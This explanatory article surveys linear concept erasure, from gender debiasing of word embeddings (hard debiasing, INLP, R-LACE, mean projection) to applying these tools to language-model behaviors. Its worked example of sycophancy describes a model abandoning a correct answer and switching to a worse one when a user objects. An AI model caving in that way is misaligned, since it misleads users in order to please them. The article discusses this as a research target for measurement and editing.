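# Linear concept erasure: from removing gender in word embeddings to removing behaviors in language models

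## Concepts as directions in a model's activations

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing the vectors inside a machine-learning model so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen concept from them, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech. Researchers began in the second half of the 2010s by trying to remove gender from word embeddings, and over the following years they developed a few practical methods into a small mathematical theory with exact guarantees. More recently, they have applied the same tools to behaviors of large language models, such as refusing a request, stating a falsehood or agreeing with a user who is wrong. All of this work treats a concept as a direction in space and relies on some linear algebra that can be explained with a two-dimensional example.

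### From words to activations

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of often a few hundred numbers that places the word at a point in a high-dimensional space. Mikolov and colleagues, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), trained such vectors to predict nearby words in text, so words that occur in similar contexts end up close together. The differences between vectors also carry meaning. In that paper, the vector for Madrid minus the vector for Spain plus the vector for France was closer to Paris than to any other word. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the famous example that King minus Man plus Woman is nearest to Queen. If the step from man to woman is roughly the same as the step from king to queen, that step is a candidate for a gender direction.

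The regularity is less consistent than the famous examples suggest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, scored 75 percent on one collection of analogy questions but under 30 percent on a larger one.

An embedding assigns a word the same vector in every sentence. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, starts from vectors of this kind (one per token, a token being a word or a piece of one) and then revises them layer by layer in the light of the surrounding text. The vector that the network computes for a token at a given layer is the token's activation. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, applies a nonlinear function at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector,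 the residual stream, and neither replaces it:

activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed the picture of the residual stream as a sum to which each layer adds its output, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, still builds on it. This matters for erasure because whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, and an edit at one layer changes the input to every later layer.

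### Probes, class means and projections

Researchers usually look for a concept in a model's activations with a linear probe. They collect activations x from many examples, label each one, and fit weights w and a bias b so that w·x + b predicts the label. The probe separates two classes with a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that accuracy depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the network under study.

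Suppose a model turns each biography into an activation of two numbers, and half the biographies describe women and half men. The second number measures how formal the writing is. The first is that formality score plus 1 for a woman or minus 1 for a man. Formality averages zero and is unrelated to gender. A woman's biography with formality 2 is then at (3, 2), and a man's with the same formality is at (1, 2). On a graph, the women's biographies lie along a diagonal line that crosses the horizontal axis at 1, and the men's lie along a parallel line that crosses it at −1.

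The class mean is the average activation of all examples with a given label, here (1, 0) for women and (−1, 0) for men. A coordinate's covariance with a label also measures the gap between class means, and is positive when the coordinate tends to be above its average for examples with the label. If the label is 1 for women and 0 for men, the covariance equals the share of women times the difference between the women's mean and the overall mean, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the first coordinate and zero for the second. When all the covariances are zero, the class means are equal and, by a 2023 theorem, no linear probe can beat a constant guess.

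A projection flattens the space onto a line, or onto a subspace when there are more dimensions, and applying it a second time changes nothing further. To erase gender here, the projection has to slide points horizontally, since that is how the class means differ. It can stop in more than one place:

- An orthogonal projection slides each point to the vertical axis, which it meets at a right angle. The points (3, 2) and (1, 2) both end at (0, 2), having moved 3 units and 1 unit.
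- An oblique projection slides each point along the same horizontal path but stops at a slanted line, say the diagonal through the origin, midway between the two groups. Both points end at (2, 2), having moved 1 unit each.

Both versions make the women's and men's biographies overlap, but the oblique one changes the data less. Earlier researchers had favored orthogonal projections because moving a point perpendicular to a given line takes it to the nearest point on that line. Belrose and colleagues showed in *LEACE* (2023) that the smallest edit is generally oblique, because erasure determines the direction in which the points must move but not the line they land on.

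In the same example, the best probe for gender subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels formality and leaves exactly 1 or −1. Its weights are (1, −1), whereas the class means differ in the horizontal direction. If an editor orthogonally projects out the probe's direction instead of the horizontal one, the class means move to (½, ½) and (−½, −½). They still differ, so a new probe can still detect some gender information. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the general point formally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A difference between means and a set of probe weights are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates, so a researcher cannot substitute one for the other without a further assumption about geometry.

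### The linear representation hypothesis

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and none was designed to represent gender. Only experiments can show whether linear tools work on them. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The component of an activation along a concept's direction would then measure how much of the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of the direction would increase it. The strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, while the weak version covers only some.

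Several kinds of evidence support the weak version, starting with word arithmetic. Linear probes have since worked for many concepts, including sentiment and truthfulness, and researchers have changed a model's output by adding a single direction to its activations. Barez and colleagues also cite results from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large dictionary. Many of those directions correspond to something a person can recognize.

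Lee and colleagues recount an experiment in which the accuracy of linear probes depended heavily on how the concept was defined. Researchers trained a small GPT-style network on records of the board game Othello and then probed its activations for the state of the board. The probes reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy when they had to tell black pieces from white ones, but 99 percent when they had to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A researcher who had tried only the first labeling might well have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

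There are also clear counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture, and one type of recurrent network stores a token's position in nested shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version is very hard to refute because it covers only "some" concepts, so a defender can always exclude a counterexample. For this reason, Lee and colleagues want every claim of linearity to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset. They also note that the mathematical arguments for linearity apply to a network's last layer, while experimenters usually find the clearest linear structure, and the most effective interventions, in the middle layers. Nobody has explained the mismatch. Researchers therefore need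 to check linearity for each erasure target and layer, and success with gender is weak evidence about other concepts.

### Readable, used, editable

Researchers often conflate the claims that a probe can read a concept from an activation, that the network uses the concept, and that editing the concept changes what the network does.

Recovering a concept from a model's activations with a probe does not show that the model uses it. The information may be there because it was in the input and nothing removed it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on separate sentences and recovered it with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where chance was 50 percent. Networks trained on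 mixed tenses scored about the same. (The probe was small and nonlinear, but the same point applies to linear probes.) Much of the information had come from the pretrained word embeddings, since accuracy fell sharply in networks that started from random embeddings, though it stayed above chance.

Even a direction that affects behavior may not show which features the network relies on. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, and split its direction into sparse-autoencoder features. Some features ranked high both in the probe and in their influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Deleting these shared features flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only in the probe flipped about 6 percent,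 and deleting random features flipped about 1 percent. Almost all the flips were from "True" to "False", so deleting the shared features steered the model's answers without making it more honest. The result comes from one model and one task.

Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes find little in them, so a low probe score is weak evidence that a site is unimportant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes found little in the parts of the activations that corresponded to the objects, but swapping those parts between images changed the answer. At the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

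A successful edit shows that the activation has causal influence, but people tend to infer more from it. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention may affect several concepts at once, or produce the wanted behavior through a pathway the network does not normally use. An edit that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the network may store a second copy of the information elsewhere.

### Erasure as a relation

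The formal definition of erasure involves a vector, a label, the joint distribution from which pairs of vector and label are drawn, and a class of predictors. An edit has erased the concept when no predictor in the class can beat the best constant guess, which is the best prediction possible without looking at the vector. If 70 percent of the biographies describe men, the constant guess is "70 percent likely a man" for everybody. Belrose and colleagues call this erasure condition "guardedness", or "linear guardedness" when the predictors are linear.

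Changing any of the four can undo the result. An edit fitted on biographies may not work on court transcripts, and an edit that works against linear predictors may not work against nonlinear ones. For example, suppose the activations for one group cluster tightly around the origin and those for the other form a ring around them. The two means coincide, so a linear classifier learns nothing, but a classifier that measures distance from the origin separates the groups perfectly.

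This matters because the rest of a language model's network, including its MLPs, processes the activations. Belrose and colleagues argue that if no predictor in a given class can recover a concept, the network cannot use it either, provided the class is expressive enough relative to the network. Linear predictors do not obviously meet this condition. Belrose and colleagues respond that nonlinear methods may be unnecessary because earlier research found that networks encode features in linear subspaces. This argument relies on the linear representation hypothesis, so its strength depends on how well the hypothesis holds for the concept being erased.

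The four parts are easy to specify for a labeled attribute, such as the gender recorded for each biography in a collection. The labels exist before any model runs, and the collection supplies the distribution. If a linear classifier predicts each person's occupation from the edited vector, equal class means ensure that the average score for each occupation is the same for women and men.

Behaviors are much harder to treat as directions. In one example of sycophancy, a model answers a question correctly, but when the user objects that the answer seems wrong, it apologizes and switches to a worse one. To find a direction for sycophancy, researchers have to create such exchanges, decide what counts as caving in and what counts as fair reconsideration, and choose the token and layer whose activation will represent the behavior. The label describes the model's later reply, and many nonlinear layers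 lie between the edited activation and that reply.

The proof behind linear erasure concerns whether linear classifiers can predict a labeled attribute. How far does it apply when the target is a behavior of a nonlinear network?

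## 2016–2019: Removing a gender direction from word embeddings

One of the first attempts to remove a concept from a model's vectors targeted gender stereotypes. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular embedding that represents each word with 300 numbers, trained on Google News text using Mikolov and colleagues' word2vec method. They kept 26,377 common words and phrases and rescaled every vector to length 1. They then ranked occupations along the line from "he" to "she". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. The ranking correlated moderately (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is.

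The numbers below come from static (context-independent) embeddings and do not carry over to the activations of a current language model. The reason the method fell short also applies to those activations, because it depends only on the geometry of projections.

### Finding the direction

The difference between "she" and "he" could serve as the gender direction by itself, but individual words can have other meanings. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" can mean to exempt from a new rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, including she–he, woman–man, mother–father and Mary–John, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. They then computed the top principal component of the ten differences, which is the single direction that accounts for most of their variation. It explained far more than any other component, whereas ten random vectors show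 no such drop after the first component. They called this unit vector g and treated it as the gender subspace, though their method also allows a subspace of several directions.

Good evidence suggested that pairs like these capture what people mean by gender. Crowd workers listed words that are female or male by definition (waitress, menswear) and words that are female or male by stereotype (sewing, football). Classifying each word by whether it was closer to "she" or "he" gave the correct gender for 92 percent of the first list and 89 percent of the second.

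The part of a word vector w that lies along g is w_g = (w·g)g. The size of w·g, averaged over words that ought to be neutral, gives a score for what the researchers call direct bias:

DirectBias = average of |cos(w, g)| over the neutral words

For 327 occupations the score was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no gender component and 1 means nothing else.

### Neutralize and equalize

The edit, known as hard debiasing, removes the gender component from "nurse" but not from "queen", since a queen is female by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions and their own judgment to pick out 218 gender-specific words, then trained a linear classifier on them to extend the list to the full vocabulary of 3 million words. The extended list had 6,449 words, and they treated every other word as neutral.

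The first step, neutralize, deletes the gender component of each neutral word and rescales what is left to length 1:

w_new = (w − w_g) / ‖w − w_g‖

This is the orthogonal projection described earlier, followed by a rescaling. It leaves a problem with pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", which differ in more than their component along g. "Babysit" may remain closer to "grandmother" even after it has lost its own gender component. The second step, equalize, makes the members of each chosen pair identical except along g. If μ is the average of the two vectors, μ_g its part along g and ν = μ − μ_g the rest, each member e becomes

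e_new = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (e_g − μ_g) / ‖e_g − μ_g‖

Both words have the same ν. The second term places them at equal distances on opposite sides of ν, and the square root keeps each vector at length 1.

As an example with invented numbers, let g point along the first of three coordinate axes, and let "grandmother" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" (0, 0.8, 0.6) and the neutralized "babysit" (0, 0.8, −0.6). The similarity of two unit vectors is their inner product, so "babysit" has a similarity of 0.64 to "grandmother" and 0.28 to "grandfather". Equalizing moves "grandmother" to (0.52, 0.8, 0.3) and "grandfather" to (−0.52, 0.8, 0.3), and both similarities become 0.46. Any neutralized word is equally similar to the two words of any equalized pair.

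Equalizing also removes distinctions that may be useful, such as the verb sense of "grandfather" in "grandfather a regulation", which "grandmother" lacks. The researchers offered a softer version that balances removing bias against preserving the original vectors, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

### What the edit changed

DirectBias over the neutralized words drops to zero by construction, so it cannot show that the method works. Bolukbasi and colleagues used analogies instead. They searched the embedding for pairs of fairly close words whose difference points the same way as "she" minus "he", and ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19 percent of the pairs before the edit and in 6 percent after it. The query "he is to doctor as she is to X" returned "nurse" before the edit and "physician" after it. The embedding performed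 about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Its scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1 on two tests of word similarity, and stayed at 57.0 on an analogy test.

Analogies are an unreliable measure of bias, however. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) pointed out that the usual code never returns a word from the query, so "man is to doctor as woman is to X" cannot return "doctor". Without that restriction, the answer to the query in the 2016 paper's title changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". The formula behind the 150 pairs has a similar limitation, because it gives a word paired with itself a score of zero. The fall from 19 to 6 percent is still a like-for-like comparison, but it shows only that fewer of the top-scoring pairs were stereotyped, not that the gender information was gone.

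Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that bias could also affect the similarities between neutral words, which they called indirect bias. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they calculated that gender accounted for 67 percent of its similarity to "softball". After the edit, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the softball end of the softball–football axis, but "bookkeeper" only fell from second to fourth. They had no ground truth for how much of a similarity is due to gender, so they judged the improvement by eye.

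### The recovery tests

In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg measured how much gender information remained in the hard-debiased embedding and in GN-GloVe, an embedding trained from scratch to push gender information into the last coordinate, which a user can then discard. They set aside words that are gendered by definition and labeled each remaining word female-biased or male-biased by its position on the he–she line in the original embedding. Then they tried several ways to recover those labels from the debiased vectors.

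For the clustering test, they took the 500 most female-biased and 500 most male-biased words and divided them into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without using labels. Random guessing would match the labels about half the time. For the neighbor test, they calculated the share of each word's nearest neighbors that were male-biased and correlated it with the word's original bias. They ran this test on the vocabulary and again on a list of professions. For the classifier test, they trained a nonlinear classifier (a support vector machine with an RBF kernel) on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to label 4,000 others.

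| Test | Hard debiasing, before | After | GN-GloVe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbor correlation, vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbor correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

(The "before" figures for GN-GloVe come from ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.)

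Gonen and Goldberg also ran the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks whether one group of words, such as career terms, is closer to male names than another group, such as family terms. The associations remained statistically significant in both embeddings, though the contrast between arts and science was barely significant after hard debiasing (p = 0.047). The WEAT results are the weakest part of their case, because *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proved that WEAT tends to overestimate bias and showed that a tester can reverse its result by choosing different reference words. For example, "door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the reference words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". The clustering and classifier results do not depend on WEAT.

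### Why so much survived

Removing one direction hardly changes which words are close to each other. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, derive a general formula for the change, which for a single direction and before any rescaling reads

w_new · z_new = w·z − (w·g)(z·g)

Removing the gender direction lowers the similarity of two words only by the product of their gender components. Two occupations with components of 0.08, the average that Bolukbasi and colleagues measured, lose 0.0064. Even two words with components of 0.3 lose only 0.09. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbors still include "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a clustering algorithm or a classifier can use them to infer its gender association. The benchmark scores held up because the edit left nearly everything in place,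 including most of what predicts gender.

Deleting the first coordinate worked in the earlier biography example only because the second coordinate, formality, was unrelated to gender. Suppose the points are now words and the second coordinate reflects how often a word appears in texts about caring for people. Female-stereotyped words might average (1, 0.8) and male-stereotyped ones (−1, −0.8). Deleting the first coordinate leaves averages of (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8), and a linear classifier can still separate many of the words using the second coordinate alone. Word vectors have 299 dimensions left after the edit, and many of them may carry a little information about gender.

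"Caring for people" is arguably a topic that a good embedding should keep. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender. The recovery tests surely pick up some similarity in topic, though they cannot measure how much. But Gonen and Goldberg were worried about uses in which the difference between topic and gender hardly matters. Because male-stereotyped words still cluster, a program that screens résumés could learn from past decisions to favor some of them and then extend the preference to others, without ever using "he" or "she".

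Hard debiasing defines gender as the direction that separates "she" from "he" and "mother" from "father". This direction measures a word's gender association well but, as Gonen and Goldberg put it, "does not determine it". Other directions can also predict a word's gender label, and a score based only on the deleted direction will be zero even if they predict it well.

Ethayarajh and colleagues worked out what removing such a direction guarantees. If we start with a list of word pairs and subtract from every other word's vector its projection onto the span of the pairs' differences, each edited word becomes exactly as associated with one member of each pair as with the other. This assumes that the embedding reproduces the word statistics of its training text without error and that some further idealizations hold. The guarantee covers only the listed pairs, so a word balanced between "man"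 and "woman" may still be unbalanced between "policeman" and "policewoman", which may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still find clusters. Hard debiasing also did not meet the conditions for the guarantee, because it rescales the vectors beforehand and removes only the top component of the differences.

A simpler method gave much the same picture. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, dropped the word lists and the equalize step and projected a single unit vector v out of the whole vocabulary:

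w_new = w − (w·v)v

They obtained v either from word pairs or from the difference between the average vectors of ten common female and ten common male first names. Their GloVe embedding had a WEAT score of 1.623 before any edit, where 0 means no bias. Projection with word pairs lowered it to 1.233 and hard debiasing to 1.221, so hard debiasing's extra steps made almost no difference on this measure. Most of the measured association remained after either method.

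Their other main test compares how professions rank by similarity to female words and to male words, where 1 means identical rankings. Removing the direction built from word pairs scored 0.996 when the test used word pairs and 0.935 when it used names. Removing the direction built from names scored 0.943 and 0.999. Each scored higher on the test that used the same kind of words, which would be expected if the score mainly reflects the definition of gender used for the edit.

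Vargas and Cotterell tested whether gender is encoded nonlinearly in word embeddings, which would prevent a linear subspace from capturing it. They built nonlinear versions of hard debiasing with five different kernels and found that these did no better than the original, including on tests of indirect bias. They concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias in word embeddings. But their nonlinear versions start from the same kind of word pairs as the original, so the comparison cannot show that the pairs capture everything a classifier could use.

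*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) later showed that the choice of directions greatly affects how well even a linear classifier can recover gender bias. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues began with GloVe words that a linear classifier could sort by gender bias without error. A linear classifier still reached 80.7 percent accuracy after they removed ten directions taken from gendered word pairs, but only 54.4 percent after they removed ten directions learned from the gender-bias labels. They learned the second set using iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method they developed in response to the recovery tests.

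## 2020–2022: Iterated projection and the adversarial game

INLP starts from vectors with labels such as "female-biased" or "male-biased" and uses a linear classifier to find the directions to delete, so it needs no list of word pairs. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers proposed several methods that start from labeled vectors, but they reached very different answers about how many directions must be deleted.

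### Train, project, repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues describe a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. If the concept has two values, the classifier's weights form a single vector w, which we can scale to length 1.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of points where w·x = 0, using x_new = x − (w·x)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project again.
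4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label every time.

After the projection, the old classifier gives every point the same score, but a new classifier may still work. In the two-dimensional biography example, projecting out the best probe's direction, (1, −1), moves a woman's biography with formality f to (f + ½, f + ½) and a man's to (f − ½, f − ½). Every biography is now on one diagonal line, but the women's are on average a little further up it, so the class means still differ and a new classifier can use that difference.

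The next pass can only delete the diagonal, which sends every biography to the origin. This removes gender, but it also removes formality, which was unrelated to gender. Deleting the horizontal direction at the start would have removed gender in one step and kept formality.

Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so a second pass does not reduce them to zero, but every pass loses information. Two points that differed only in the deleted direction become the same point, and no later step can separate them. For a two-valued concept, the rank of the data (the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary) falls by one at each pass, so data of rank r still have a rank of at least r − n after n passes. The vectors also get shorter each time, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that they eventually shrink to zero if the passes continue.

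Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues proved limits on this harm. Each new classifier is trained on data that have no component along the directions already deleted, so its weights are orthogonal to all the earlier ones, provided the loss is convex and gradient descent starts from zero. The separate projections then combine into a single orthogonal projection, and their order does not matter. They also showed that one pass changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components along w, so two equally male-biased words stay exactly as far apart as before.

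On GloVe word vectors, 35 passes of INLP lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at telling female-biased from male-biased words from 100 percent to 49.3 percent, about chance. INLP also did much better than hard debiasing on Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test, where the overlap between two k-means clusters and the gender labels fell from 100 percent to 0.31 percent. The improvement was much smaller on the neighbor test, where the correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its neighbors fell from 0.852 to 0.734. A small neural network could still recover the labels with 85 percent accuracy, which is consistent with the method's claim because INLP deals only with linear classifiers.

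### Predicting occupations from biographies

Word lists are an artificial test, so researchers also needed a task in which relying on gender could cause harm. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) supplied one in *Bias in Bios*, which much of the later work on erasure uses. They collected about 399,000 short biographies from the web and labeled each with the subject's gender (woman or man) and one of 28 professions. A classifier has to predict the profession from the text, roughly as an automated recruiting system might. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues used the 393,423 biographies that were still online, with 65 percent for training, 10 for development and 25 for testing.

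The usual measure of bias on this dataset is the gap in true positive rates. For a profession y,

gap(y) = P(predict y | woman, true profession y) − P(predict y | man, true profession y)

In an invented example, a classifier that correctly identifies 70 percent of female surgeons and 85 percent of male surgeons has a gap of −0.15 for that profession. The root mean square of the gaps across all 28 professions gives a single score, ideally 0.

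Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues represented each biography as a vector in three ways: its word counts, the sum of its FastText word embeddings, and an activation from the last layer of BERT, a transformer language model. They applied INLP to the vectors and then trained a linear classifier to predict profession from the result. Linear erasure suits this setting well because only a linear classifier uses the edited vectors.

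They changed the loop so that each pass trained the gender classifier only on biographies from a single profession, picked at random. They did this because a classifier can still tell female nurses from male nurses even when the full set of biographies has no linear gender information.

| | Word counts | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender classifiers trained | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Profession accuracy, before | 78.2% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
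| Profession accuracy, after | 80.1% | 73.0% | 75.2% |
| True-positive-rate gap, before | 0.203 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| True-positive-rate gap, after | 0.124 | 0.089 | 0.095 |

INLP cut the gap by about half for FastText and BERT but lowered accuracy by five to six points. The classifier's errors also followed existing imbalances less closely, as the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470 with BERT. De-Arteaga and colleagues had tried deleting names and pronouns from the text, which left a correlation of 0.71 when the classifier used word embeddings. INLP lowered it to 0.425 without deleting them, so much of the gender signal must come from other words.

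The gap in true positive rates did not close, and the method does not guarantee that it will. Removing linear gender information is meant to stop a linear classifier from predicting gender, while equal true positive rates require an occupation classifier to be right equally often about women and men who have the same job. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues claim only that the two tend to go together.

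### A game between a predictor and a projection

INLP deletes the direction that predicts the concept best. What an editor needs is the direction whose deletion makes prediction hardest, and the biography example shows that these can be different. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, wrote the problem as a game between two players:

min over θ, max over P in 𝒫ₖ, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

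Here xₙ is a vector, yₙ its label, θ the weights of a linear predictor and ℓ the loss, which is large when the prediction is bad. 𝒫ₖ is the set of orthogonal projections P = I − WᵀW that delete k directions. These directions are the rows of W, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. One player chooses θ to lower the loss, and the other chooses which directions to delete to raise it. The editor fixes k in advance and should pick the smallest value that leaves the predictor no better than guessing.

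For squared loss, the game has an exact solution. Suppose the vectors and labels both average zero, and stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a column y. The best projection deletes a single direction, Xᵀy, whose entries are proportional to each coordinate's covariance with the label. After this deletion, no combination of coordinates covaries with the label, so zero weights are optimal for the predictor, and its average squared error equals the variance of the labels. No projection could make the error higher, because the predictor can always use zero weights. INLP would start by deleting the direction of the ordinary regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. In the biography example, those weights point along (1, −1), while Xᵀy points along (1, 0), the horizontal direction.

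Logistic regression is a more natural choice for a yes-or-no label, but Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues found no exact solution for it, so they used gradient steps. The set 𝒫ₖ makes this difficult because a gradient method has to pass through the matrices between one projection and another, and those are generally not in 𝒫ₖ. For example, the average of a projection that deletes the first of two coordinates and one that deletes the second is a matrix that halves both coordinates, which is not a projection.

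Their method, R-LACE, therefore fills the gaps. In a space of D dimensions, a projection that deletes k directions has k eigenvalues equal to 0 and D − k equal to 1. (An eigenvalue here is the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks one of its principal directions.) R-LACE allows any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are between 0 and 1 and add up to D − k. This larger set is the convex hull of 𝒫ₖ, which mathematicians call the Fantope. The optimization then alternates:

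1. Hold P fixed and take a gradient step on θ that lowers the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and take a gradient step on P that raises the loss.
3. Move P back into the Fantope by subtracting the same constant from every eigenvalue and clipping the results to between 0 and 1, with the constant chosen so that the total comes out right.
4. After many rounds, turn P into a true projection by setting its k smallest eigenvalues to 0 and the others to 1.

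The alternation may not converge, because the two players can cycle, and Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues saw the loss move unevenly in their runs. On GloVe, they therefore ran 50,000 rounds. Every 1,000 rounds, they froze the projection P, trained a predictor against it until the predictor stopped improving, and recorded the predictor's loss. They kept the P with the highest loss. In every experiment, they found a P that limited the predictor to the accuracy of always guessing the majority class.

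"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" describes the relaxed game as convex–concave, which would mean that a mixture of two projections is never worse for the editor than the two are on average. This claim seems too strong. The half-and-half matrix above is in the Fantope, but it hides nothing, since a predictor can undo it by doubling its weights. The case for R-LACE is that it worked in the paper's experiments.

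### One direction was enough for gender

By removing one direction (k = 1), R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on GloVe vectors from 100 percent to almost 50 percent. INLP had not reached that level after removing 20 directions, and removing up to ten principal components of Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs did not significantly change the accuracy. After R-LACE, the vectors matched human judgments of word similarity about as well as before, with a correlation of 0.392, compared with 0.399 for the original vectors.

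The results on the biographies were similar. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues first compressed the BERT activations to 300 dimensions, then applied each method and retrained the profession classifier. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5 percent of the time.

| Edit to BERT activations | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
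| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

One well-chosen direction did what took INLP about 100, and it cost 0.3 points of profession accuracy instead of 7.2.

This changed how researchers had to interpret the INLP results. In 2020, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had concluded that the gender subspace spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions", because INLP kept finding new ones that predicted gender. But a direction can predict gender just because it is at an angle to the one that matters, like (1, −1) and the diagonal in the biography example. The number of passes INLP needs is therefore weak evidence of how many dimensions the concept occupies.

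The same experiments are less encouraging about fairness. When Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict professions before deleting any directions, deleting one direction left a linear classifier hardly able to predict gender, with its accuracy falling from 96.9 to 54.6 percent. But the profession classifier's gap between women and men only fell from 0.123 to 0.117, and deleting 100 directions only lowered it to 0.115. They concluded that the connection between the two measures "is not clear cut".

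They also tried a common alternative, training BERT itself against an adversary that predicts gender from its activations. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was below 55 percent, but a new classifier trained on the same activations reached over 99 percent. The gender information was still there, even though many researchers would take the adversary's low accuracy as success. The only meaningful test of an erasure is therefore a classifier trained after the edit.

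### Deleting the difference in means

If one direction is enough, there may be a quicker way to find it than 50,000 rounds of a game. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed mean projection, which subtracts one class mean from the other and deletes the resulting direction:

w = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖, and x_new = x − (w·x)w

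Mean projection needs n − 1 directions for n classes. In the biography example, w is the horizontal direction, so mean projection gives the right answer immediately.

They also explained why INLP needs repeated projections. It usually relies on a support vector machine (SVM), which chooses the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Only the points near the boundary affect its position, whereas every point affects a mean. The SVM therefore produces the same w for two datasets with the same outer edges, even if most of the points in one of them are clustered so that the classes stay separated after the projection.

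On GloVe, a single mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6 percent, while INLP needed 14 passes to reach that level. The single projection also disturbed the words' neighborhoods less. On the biographies, Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed one mean difference for each of the 28 professions and got results close to those of INLP with 300 classifiers. With BERT, their method had a profession accuracy of 75.2 percent and a gap of 0.083, compared with 74.7 percent and 0.065 for INLP.

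*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reported that mean projection works well in practice, but warned that a few outliers could defeat it. Belrose and colleagues later proved in *LEACE* that it achieves linear guardedness. Both are right, because the proof is about loss, and outliers can still let a linear classifier reach high accuracy. Suppose that after the projection one group has nine points at −1 and one at 9, and the other group has ten points at 0. Both means are 0, so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on logistic loss or any other convex loss, and ordinary training would learn to ignore the input. But a rule that puts everything below −0.5 in the first group gets 19 of the 20 points right.

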